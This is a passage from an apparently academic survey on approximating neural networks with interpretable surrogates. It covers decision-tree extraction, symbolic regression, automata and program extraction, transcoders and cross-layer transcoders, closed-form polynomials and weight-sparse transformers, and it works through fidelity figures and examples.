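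6. For each new branch, it runs the network on more inputs to check whether almost all of them get the same class. If they do, the branch ends in a final leaf.
7. It repeats steps 3 to 6 until only final leaves remain or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

The score in step 3 is

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree is wrong at that leaf. For example, a leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs with a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.02, while one that receives 10 per cent with a fidelity of 0.70 scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands the smaller one first.

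The tests in step 5 can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". One such test replaces the 462-leaf tree for "at least five of the ten inputs are 1".

The generated inputs are less realistic than the training data. TREPAN draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject only to the tests higher up the tree. It may therefore generate a patient with the height of a small child and the weight of an adult, and choose a test because it matches the network's output for that patient.

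Craven and Shavlik applied TREPAN to networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. The table compares averages for the extracted trees with averages for trees that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the data.

| Task | Agreement with the network | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Conditions in those tests | Tests in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
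| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

The largest reduction was on protein-coding DNA, where TREPAN's tree had ten tests and C4.5's had 155. TREPAN's tree was also slightly more accurate. The number of tests understates the complexity of TREPAN's tree, since each test has 3.6 conditions on average. Craven and Shavlik used the counts of tests and conditions as proxies for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

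### Active sampling

Like TREPAN, the algorithm in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) generates inputs for each part of the tree, but it draws them from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training inputs. Each component of the mixture can represent a different kind of patient, so the generated inputs keep some of the correlations that TREPAN ignores. The tests on the way to a leaf limit each input variable to a range, and the algorithm samples directly from the part of the mixture inside those ranges.

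Direct sampling matters most deep in the tree, where few inputs reach any given leaf. An older method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches it, collecting 1,000 of them takes about a million draws.

The table compares how closely the algorithm's trees and those of CART, a standard algorithm, imitate neural networks. For the medical classifiers, the table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's positive answers that match the network's with the share of the network's positive answers that the tree reproduces. A perfect match scores 1. The last two rows give the mean squared difference from the network, so lower is better.

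| Network's task | Active sampling | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (F1) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Skin disease (F1) | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer (F1) | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy (squared error) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades (squared error) | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The improvements are consistent but mostly small. A greater benefit may be that the trees vary less between runs. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same test in the same position. With 20,000 samples per test, the tests matched 67 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the older method. About a third of the tests still differed, so a reader shouldn't attach much meaning to any particular one.

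The diabetes model was a random forest, and the tree fitted to it had 31 nodes, including the leaves. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to avoid diabetes. In the data, patients in this group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with an earlier visit. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs preventive care might therefore withdraw that care from people who were at low risk only because they were receiving it.

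A list of each feature's overall importance would not have revealed this pattern, because it is confined to one group of patients. But the forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 against the true diagnoses, so a tree that matched it faithfully described a poor predictor.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether 46 graduate students could use the tree. For one question, the students had to work out which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication. With the tree, 91 per cent answered correctly, compared with 65 per cent with a shorter list of if-then rules. A rule in such a list applies only if none of the earlier ones do, so readers have to keep the earlier rules in mind.

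### Guarantees, optimal trees and exact trees

With active sampling, the extracted tree provably approaches the tree that a greedy algorithm would build with unlimited data, choosing the best test at each step without looking ahead, as the number of samples grows. That tree is not necessarily close to f, or even the best tree of its size.

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses decision trees to study gender bias in BERT-based language models, and bounds how often a tree disagrees with the model it approximates. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability over the choice of samples.

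Guarantees of this kind can require many more inputs if they have to cover every tree the algorithm might have chosen. There are at most 20¹⁵ × 2¹⁶ trees of depth four over 20 yes-or-no inputs. By a standard bound, about 12,000 random inputs are enough to measure the agreement of all of them to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Checking one finished tree to the same precision and confidence takes about 740 fresh inputs.

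An exact search, unlike a greedy one, finds the best tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solvers for optimal decision trees could be reused on a network by replacing the true labels with the network's outputs. The user could also constrain the tree, for example by requiring that the predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises. The paper only proposes this use for networks, and exact searches become very slow as the trees grow.

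In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert several kinds of network with piecewise linear activation functions into exactly equivalent trees. Each test in a tree checks which linear segment of an activation function applies, and each leaf holds a linear function. The network for |x| becomes a tree with one test, x > 0, and the leaves x and −x.

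For larger networks, each test involves a weighted sum of many inputs, and the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of units. Monke and colleagues accept that the tree may be too complex to understand, and instead use it to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. They report that working with image networks may still take too much time and memory.

Local trees also have trouble with deeper networks. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted linear functions, ordinary trees and neural decision trees, a hybrid of trees and networks, around individual inputs on five datasets. The linear functions lost fidelity fastest as the networks gained layers. The ordinary trees stopped improving or got worse once the networks had more than two or three layers, which the paper attributes to each test in a tree using only one input feature. The hybrids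 kept higher fidelity but are presumably harder to read.

### Why parity defeats small trees

Some simple functions can't be represented by a small tree, whatever algorithm is used to fit it. For example, the parity function on ten inputs, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network with one layer of ten ReLU units can compute this function exactly, using 121 weights and biases.

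Suppose a network computes the parity of ten bits. If we know nine of them, the output still depends on the tenth. When all combinations of bits are equally likely, half of those that reach any leaf after nine or fewer single-bit tests have the output 1 and half have 0. Every decision tree of depth nine therefore agrees with the network on exactly 50 per cent of combinations, the same as a constant function. A tree that computes parity exactly needs 1,024 leaves, one for each combination.

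Greedy algorithms also fail on parity, because no first test separates the classes at all. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm stops when the best test brings no gain, so with unlimited samples it would return a single leaf. An optimal solver limited to depth nine would do no better than that leaf.

In principle, four m-of-n tests of the form "at least m of the ten inputs are 1" are enough to find the exact number of ones, and hence the parity. But TREPAN doesn't allow this, because it restricts using the same feature in several m-of-n tests on one path. Its search would also have trouble finding the first test, since any test that leaves out even one input gives no information about parity.

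### When a tree keeps growing

With real networks, a more common experience is that a larger tree always fits a little better. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied whether such growth ever has to stop. They consider a classifier with two classes and a set of simple tests from which to build trees, and ask what depth is necessary for every input distribution and every desired accuracy. They prove that exactly one of three things is true:

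- For some distribution, no tree gets beyond a certain accuracy.
- Trees can reach any accuracy for any distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits the depth they need.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for points inside a disk in the plane and 0 for points outside. A decision tree that tests only a point's horizontal position can't distinguish a point inside the disk from one directly above it that lies outside. If the tree can instead divide the plane along straight lines in any direction, it can follow the circle as closely as we like with enough cuts. However, the more the inputs concentrate near the circle, the more cuts the tree needs for the same accuracy.

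If a gap around the disk contains no inputs, a fixed number of cuts is enough, because the edges of a polygon can fit inside the gap. For a disk of radius 1, eight cuts are enough when the gap is 0.1 wide, and 23 when it is 0.01 wide. The polygon makes no errors, however the inputs are distributed on either side of the gap.

No intermediate case exists, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the required error shrinks. The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than guessing. If they can't, Bressan and colleagues combine the difficult distributions into a single one on which any proposed limit on depth fails. If they can, a majority vote among a fixed number of these trees can reach any accuracy. One can then turn the vote into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each leaf of the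 result, and so on.

This result applies when the set of tests is simple in a technical sense, which includes thresholds on single inputs and straight cuts. For richer sets of tests, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth grows at most logarithmically in 1/error.

A tree that needs more and more leaves to match a network may be using the wrong tests. Suppose a network outputs 1 when x₁ > x₂, but each test in the tree can involve only one input. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, a tree can divide the range of x₁ into 25 equal strips and compare x₂ with the middle of each strip. This tree has 50 leaves and agrees with the network on 99 per cent of inputs. Reaching 99.9 per cent takes 500 leaves. If x₁ and x₂ never differ by more than 0.05, as with two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart, the 50-leaf tree's agreement falls to about 90 per cent. Allowing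 the test x₁ > x₂ reduces the tree to two leaves with no error.

Even if the fitted tree keeps growing, a fixed depth may still exist, because the theorem is about which trees exist and a greedy algorithm may miss a shallow one. The fixed depth may also be far too large to be useful. Parity of ten bits is what Bressan and colleagues call uniformly interpretable, because a tree of depth ten is always exact, but that tree has 1,024 leaves, which is too many to read comfortably.

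### Training the network to fit a small tree

*Beyond Sparsity* (2018), by Wu, Hughes and colleagues, introduced tree regularisation, which changes the network instead of the tree. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the method finds a tree that reproduces the network's predictions, measures the average number of tests on a path through the tree, and penalises the network when this number is high.

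Training adjusts the weights by following slopes, but the path length has no useful slope, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the tree as it is and occasionally changes it abruptly. The method therefore trains a second model to estimate the path length from the network's weights, and uses this smooth estimate as the penalty. Training the second model requires fitting trees to many versions of the network, which slows the whole process. The estimate can also be wrong, particularly for weights unlike those the second model was trained on. Too strong a penalty will reduce accuracy, since a network that behaves exactly like a small tree can't predict better than that tree.

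*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares tree regularisation with penalties computed directly from the weights, which need no second model. For each dataset, the comparison uses the smallest tree that predicted as well as an ordinary network. Trees extracted from networks trained with the paper's L1-orthogonal penalty had a fidelity of at least 0.90 in all but one case. Regularisation in general made the trees smaller and, in most cases, more faithful.

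This is useful for someone who is about to train a network and wants to be able to explain it. Like the penalty for linear surrogates, it can't explain a network already in use. If the regularised network is almost identical to a small tree, there may be little reason to keep the network.

### Symbolic regression

A formula can express slopes, products and ratios that a tree can only approximate in steps. Symbolic regression searches for the form of the formula as well as its coefficients. The user chooses which operations the formula can use, such as addition, multiplication, division and square roots. A typical search starts with random formulas, adjusts their constants to reduce D, and keeps the best ones. It then changes a few symbols, swaps parts between formulas, and repeats this many times.

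The search keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length, which gives a trade-off curve between error and length. Length is the number of symbols, where each number, variable and operation counts as one. Some of the formulas for |x| on [−1, 1] are as follows.

| Formula | Symbols | D(f,g) | R² fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0 |
| x · x | 3 | 0.0333 | 0.60 |
| √(x · x) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
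| x · x + 1/6 | 5 | 0.0056 | 0.933 |
| 3/16 + 15/16 · x · x | 7 | 0.0052 | 0.9375 |

Without the square root, x² + 1/6 would be a sensible choice, because going from three symbols to five reduces the error by a factor of six, while the next two reduce it by only 6 per cent. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used a similar rule, choosing the formula at which the logarithm of the error drops most per added unit of complexity.

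If the vocabulary includes the square root, the search can find an exact formula with only four symbols. That formula is also correct outside the interval, whereas x² + 1/6 gives 4.17 at x = 2. A formula that fits well on p can therefore be badly wrong elsewhere. The two results differ here only because the search used a different vocabulary for each.

The number of possible formulas limits the method to functions of a few inputs. With one constant and four operations that each combine two terms, there are about ten trillion ways to write a formula of 13 symbols for ten inputs, compared with about 1.2 billion for two. A search can't try all of them in either case, but it is much more likely to find a good formula when there are only two inputs.

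Cranmer and colleagues made the search for a formula easier by choosing a network whose parts they could fit separately. They trained graph networks to predict how particles move. One part of such a network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another combines the messages that each particle receives. The researchers also trained the network to use as few numbers as possible in each message. For simulated particles, the fitted formulas recovered known force laws, such as those of springs and gravity. The messages matched the forces only after a linear transformation, since the rest of the network can undo any rotation or rescaling.

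They also applied the method to simulations of dark matter and found a new formula for how concentrated the matter is at a given place. On kinds of data missing from training, this formula predicted better than the network they extracted it from.

This is a good result for physics, but it counts against the formula as an interpretation of the network, because a formula that is right where the network is wrong can't explain the network's errors. The formula does show what the network learned within the range of its training data. Researchers also rarely know in advance how to divide a network into parts with few inputs, and no one has found a short formula in terms of pixels for a network trained on photographs.

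### Automata from recurrent networks

Trees and formulas take a fixed number of inputs, but many networks read sequences of any length. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only a limited number of states, and a table gives the next state for each state and symbol.

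To compute parity, an automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. These two states replace the tree's 1,024 leaves and work for sequences of any length. Six states are enough to determine whether at least five symbols are 1.

One way to extract an automaton is to run the network on many sequences and group similar hidden states. Angluin's L* algorithm is a more systematic method that relies on the network's answers. It treats two beginnings of a sequence as the same state if they lead to the same answers after every continuation it has tried. For parity, "1" and "11" belong to different states because the network's answers to them differ even with no continuation. "11" and the empty sequence belong to the same state because they lead to the same answer after every continuation.

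L* also needs a way to check whether its automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, to find a sequence on which they differ. Checking every sequence is impossible because there are infinitely many. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) instead compares the automaton with a coarse grouping of the network's hidden states. When the automaton and the grouping disagree on a sequence, running the network on that sequence shows which of them to refine. This search also found sequences that a network got wrong despite a perfect score on its test set.

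Automata fail when a task requires unlimited memory. Checking whether brackets are balanced, for example, means counting how many are open. An automaton needs a separate state for each count, so handling up to 50 open brackets takes 52 states, including one for sequences that have already failed. A program with a single counter is much shorter and has no such limit.

### Programs from a network's hidden states

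Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs of this more general kind in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their method trains a recurrent network on a task and simplifies it, then tries to represent its hidden states as integers or bits. If this works, the network becomes a table that gives the next integers for each input. Symbolic regression then looks for short formulas that reproduce the table, and the method writes the result as Python code.

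The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, such as simple arithmetic on sequences. GPT-4, which wrote programs without access to a network's internals, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks the method solved. The resulting programs are short enough to read, and their variables correspond to quantities the network stores. But the tasks were small and had exact answers. If a network's hidden states don't fall into a regular pattern, the method has no table of integers to start from.

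### Logic programs for preferences

Fossemò and colleagues used logic programs to approximate networks they had trained to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer. A typical program rewards meat, vegetables and difficult recipes, and penalises stewing in general but dairy products only in first courses. Its rules are ranked, and a lower-ranked rule matters only when two recipes tie on the higher-ranked ones. The programs have at most five rules and are easy to put into words.

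The programs' fidelity as global surrogates was between 65 and 74 per cent for the ten people whose networks were most accurate. These figures may overstate how often the programs matched the networks. There are three possible answers, since the network can also be uncertain, and average precision and recall against the network were below 50 per cent. Together, these facts suggest that the fidelity measure also gives credit for each wrong answer that a program rules out. On such a measure, a program that gives the network's answer in 55 per cent of cases scores 70 per cent, and random guessing scores 56 per cent.

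The search for rules was also slow. With 190 pairs of recipes and all the features, finding a program took more than six hours on average and gave the lowest fidelity, 65 per cent. Reducing the data to a few combined features cut the time to about a minute or less, but the resulting programs had fewer than two rules on average. More examples did not reliably help. Programs fitted to 105 pairs did better than those fitted to 190. Fossemò and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample being less similar to the network's training data.

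Local programs appear much more faithful. The table shows results for programs fitted to 105 pairs, which the researchers made by adding random noise to the pair they wanted to explain.

| Size of the noise | Fidelity | Average number of rules | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 2.57 | 16 minutes |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.43 | 3 minutes |
| 0.01 | 97% | 1.06 | 4 seconds |
| 0.001 | 98% | 1.00 | 4 seconds |

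The highest figures are high mostly because the programs had little to explain. With very small noise, the network can give the same answer for more than 90 per cent of the altered pairs, and one rule is enough to reproduce that answer. Fossemò and colleagues also tested each local program only on the pair it was meant to explain, and left out the 5 to 10 per cent of cases in which the search returned no rules. Results at a noise level of 0.1 are more informative, because the network's answers vary enough that the rules have to distinguish between pairs.

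### Code written by language models

A language model can also write g as ordinary code. Someone gives it a sample of inputs with the network's outputs, runs the function it writes, shows it the inputs with the largest residuals, and asks for a revision. Unlike the search for a formula or logic program, this doesn't require a fixed vocabulary. The code can contain loops, counters and named intermediate steps, and the names can make the code easier to follow.

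The main risk is that the language model recognises the task and writes a correct program for it instead of describing the network. Suppose a network sorts lists of numbers but makes mistakes only when a number appears twice. If 1 per cent of the lists in the sample contain repeated numbers, a standard sorting function agrees with the network on at least 99 per cent of the sample. The function is short and readable, but it does not reveal the network's errors on repeated numbers, which are what a user most needs to know about. The language models that Poché and colleagues used as readers also relied on recognising the task.

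A program can also fail in the opposite way, by reproducing the sample with a long list of special cases instead of describing a rule. Limiting the program's length discourages this, and testing it on new inputs reveals it. Measuring agreement separately on inputs where the network is wrong reveals the first problem, because the sorting function would score zero there, however high its overall agreement.

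## Replacing parts of a language model

A language model takes text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Even among ordinary prompts, the correct next tokens depend on a huge number of unrelated facts, such as Michael Jordan's sport, the country whose capital is Copenhagen, and the sum of 36 and 59. Each fact that g reproduces makes it longer, so no g short enough to read can closely imitate the whole model.

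A small g may still work for one narrow task or for inputs near one prompt. To study more of the model, researchers build a replacement model, in which simpler imitations replace some of the components and the rest stay the same. They can fit g to a component just as they would to a whole network, because they can record the component's inputs and outputs on any text.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer has a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers twice. First, attention adds information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one layer of neurons, processes each token's hidden state separately and adds its output. Researchers have mostly replaced the MLPs so far. Their neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts.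 A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied a surrogate for a single MLP called a transcoder. Its input x is the same as the MLP's, the hidden state of one token, and it computes its output in two steps:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

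Each number in z(x) is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to a hidden state, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder multiplies by the activation and adds to the output. The MLP has much the same form, but the transcoder has more features than the MLP has neurons, and only a few features are active on any one token. Similarly, any nonzero input to the two-unit network for |x| activates exactly one of its units.

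Training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(x)

over hidden states that come from ordinary text. The average of the first term is D(f,g), where f is the MLP, g is the transcoder and p is the distribution of those hidden states. The second term is a complexity penalty that favours having few active features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer active features.

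The penalty also distorts the features that remain. Suppose a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1 supplies the whole output, and an activation of a would reproduce the MLP's output exactly. If z is the feature's actual activation, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the activation is too low by λ/2 however large a is.

Dunefsky and colleagues examined a feature in the first layer of GPT-2, a small language model. They multiplied the feature's encoder vector by the vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the token's direct contribution to the feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. They could therefore guess what the feature responds to without running the model on any text.

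Transcoders also make it easier to see how features in different layers are connected. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product in brackets is the same for every input. With the original MLP in between, the strength of the connection would depend on which neurons were active, so a researcher could measure it for only one input at a time.

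Dunefsky and colleagues measured fidelity by replacing the MLP with the transcoder and recording how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. This measurement is a useful addition to D because a small error in one direction of the hidden state may change the prediction more than a large error in another.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder for one MLP leaves all the other MLPs unexplained. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP in a language model at once. They worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to ℓ:

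ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty on each feature levels off as its activation grows, so it comes closer to counting active features and shrinks strong ones less than the simpler penalty does.

A feature that writes to several layers can replace a chain of features. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

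A CLT is much larger than the MLPs it replaces. If the hidden state has d numbers, the model has L layers, and each layer has e × d features, the CLT has ed²(L² + 3L)/2 weights. With d = 1,000, L = 20 and e = 32, that is about 7.4 billion weights, while twenty MLPs with 4,000 neurons each would have about 160 million. Measured by parameter count, the CLT is 46 times as complex as the MLPs it is meant to explain. The argument for calling it simpler depends entirely on how few features are active at a time and whether people can tell what each one represents.

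### How often the replacement model agrees

In the full replacement model, the CLT supplies all the MLP outputs and attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using their largest CLT for that model, which has 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50 per cent of the prompts.

The test set contained only prompts on which the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Leaving out the easy cases probably lowered the agreement rate, so 50 per cent isn't an estimate for ordinary text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the prompts were short and resembled the CLT's training data, and that agreement on the top token doesn't show whether the probabilities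 match. They add that fidelity is higher on factual recall and syntax than on complex reasoning or arithmetic.

The individual layers fit much better than an agreement rate of 50 per cent might suggest. The average normalised error in the MLP outputs was about 11.5 per cent, which corresponds to an R² fidelity of about 0.885 if the normalisation is by variance. But the errors accumulate in the replacement model, because each layer receives hidden states that already contain the errors of the layers before it. The CLT was trained on hidden states from the original model, so these inputs are unlike those it was fitted to.

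Small errors in the replaced layers can produce a large final error, depending on how later layers change them. Suppose each of 17 replaced layers adds an error equal to 1 per cent of the hidden state and multiplies the error it receives by a factor r. The final error is 1 + r + r² + … + r¹⁶ per cent, which is about 5 per cent if r = 0.8, 17 per cent if r = 1 and 106 per cent if r = 1.2. Each layer fits equally well in all three cases, so a researcher has to run the complete replacement model to find out how accurate it is.

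### Error terms

Ameisen and colleagues needed a closer match to study particular prompts, so they built a local replacement model for each one. According to Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, this model adds the CLT's error, called an error term, back to its output at each layer, which restores the original MLP outputs. It also holds fixed the original model's factors for rescaling the hidden state and its attention patterns, which set how much information each token receives from each earlier one. The local replacement model's outputs therefore match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

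This match is not evidence that the CLT is a good surrogate, because any g matches f at x₀ once its error there is added. If e = f(x₀) − g(x₀), then g(x₀) + e = f(x₀). For example, the flat line g(x) = 1/2 is useless as a description of |x|, but adding an error term of 0.4 makes it exact at x₀ = 0.9. The corrected line still gives 0.9 at x = 0.8, where the correct value is 0.8. Similarly, a CLT that always output zero would match perfectly, because its error terms would equal the MLPs' outputs.

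The size of the error terms shows how much of the computation the CLT has captured. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these direct contributions as links in an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, tokens, error terms and possible outputs. They then compute two scores from the graph. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is stricter, and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the tokens of the prompt.

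For a prompt that the model completes with the word "telephone", the CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Their longer paths probably explain most of this difference. If each step gets a share c of its input from features or tokens, the share left after k steps is cᵏ. With the path lengths from the prompt about capitals, this gives 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the separate transcoders. The agreement may be partly luck, because those lengths come from a different prompt.

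Error terms can also make a graph uninformative. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled letters and odd capitalisation. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. People investigating attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often interested in unusual prompts like this one.

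The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it would not explain attention even if the error terms were small. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year, because that happened through attention.

### An addition problem

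The method has nevertheless produced explanations that people can check. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku contained several parallel paths. Some computed the approximate size of the sum. Another went from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, through features for that pair of digits, to features for sums ending in 5.

The features for pairs of digits are necessary because a feature adds up the contributions from its inputs. For any feature computed directly from the two numbers, the contributions from 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on both of the first two sums must therefore be active on at least one of the other two. So no feature can respond to all sums of 5, and only those, without an intermediate step.

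To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the sum about the right size. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91. The same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the explanation is only partly right.

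If attention is fixed, testing the effect of one feature on another that it is directly linked to confirms almost nothing, because the effect follows from the weights. Testing effects that pass through other features is more informative. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes in the hidden state had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later (1 would mean the same direction), but they diverged substantially over further layers. This is expected partly because the local replacement model keeps its error terms constant, even when a change to the input would alter the CLT's error.

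### Is the replacement easier to understand?

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token. The largest CLT for Haiku, which had 30 million features in total, averaged 235. A 20-token prompt would activate about 1,800 features in the first and 4,700 in the second. The complete graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues make graphs readable by removing the nodes with the least influence on the output. The table shows the result for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score counts everything removed as error.

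| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs has more than three times as many parts as the eight-coefficient model that confused readers in the apartment experiment. The researchers reduced the number of parts further by grouping similar features by hand, which takes time and discards information. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain.

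A reader also has to know what each feature represents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random features from a transcoder for a model with 410 million parameters. They found a clear pattern in 41 features, a possible pattern in eight and none in one. They mixed these with 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a related tool that reconstructs a hidden state instead of imitating an MLP, and judged them all without knowing which tool each feature came from. Among the autoencoder's features, they found a clear pattern in 38, a possible pattern in eight and none in four. This suggests that people can label most features, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, since a pattern in the texts that activate a feature most strongly may not hold in texts that activate it less.

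Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs had more interpretable features, according to two measures computed by language models. A larger CLT can also make it harder to find a feature that matches a simple label. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" was active on only some of the prompts, and these features became more specialised as the CLT grew.

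Arithmetic is one of the few areas where it is possible to check a label against every possible input. The researchers ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled a feature for the digits 6 and 9 as a feature for all sums ending in 5. If such a feature is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 in either order, it is active on 200 of the additions. The wrong label predicts activity on 1,000, and 800 of those predictions are false. The label is still correct on 92 per cent of all the additions, but a label that predicted no activity at all would be correct on 98 per cent. Researchers should therefore test a label separately on inputs where it predicts activity and inputs where it does not.

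### Polynomials

An MLP can also be replaced with a polynomial. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the polynomials that approximate MLPs with one hidden layer with the smallest squared error, assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. It computes the coefficients directly from the MLP's weights, without training.

For a single ReLU neuron whose input has a standard normal distribution, the best linear approximation has an R² of 0.73. The best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x², with an R² of 0.97. The best quadratic for a layer is the weighted sum of the best quadratics for its neurons, so the method works for any number of neurons.

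The paper tested the approximations on simple image classifiers and used them to design small changes to images that would mislead the polynomial. These changes also misled the original network. This is better evidence than a high R² alone, because it shows the polynomial captured something the network relies on.

The difficulty is the size of the polynomial, which involves dkⁿ numbers for degree n and an MLP with k inputs and d neurons. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, that is 4 billion for a quadratic and 4 trillion for a cubic, so there is little one can do if the quadratic fits badly. The paper suggests applying the method to transformers by splitting the quadratic into simpler parts, but a hidden state of 1,000 numbers would give a million parts. The Gaussian assumption is another choice of p. Where this assumption is too restrictive, the paper recommends further fitting on real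 samples.

### Sparse weights and simpler operations

Another approach trains a new language model that is easier to read and links it to the one researchers want to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes OpenAI models in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. Each neuron then has few connections, and researchers can often draw on a whiteboard the circuit, or part of the model, that performs a simple task.

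Such a sparse model is separate from the model people use, and its circuits may differ. The paper therefore adds "bridges" at each layer that link the sparse model's hidden states to those of an ordinary model, so that the sparse model can replace the ordinary one. It presents these results as preliminary.

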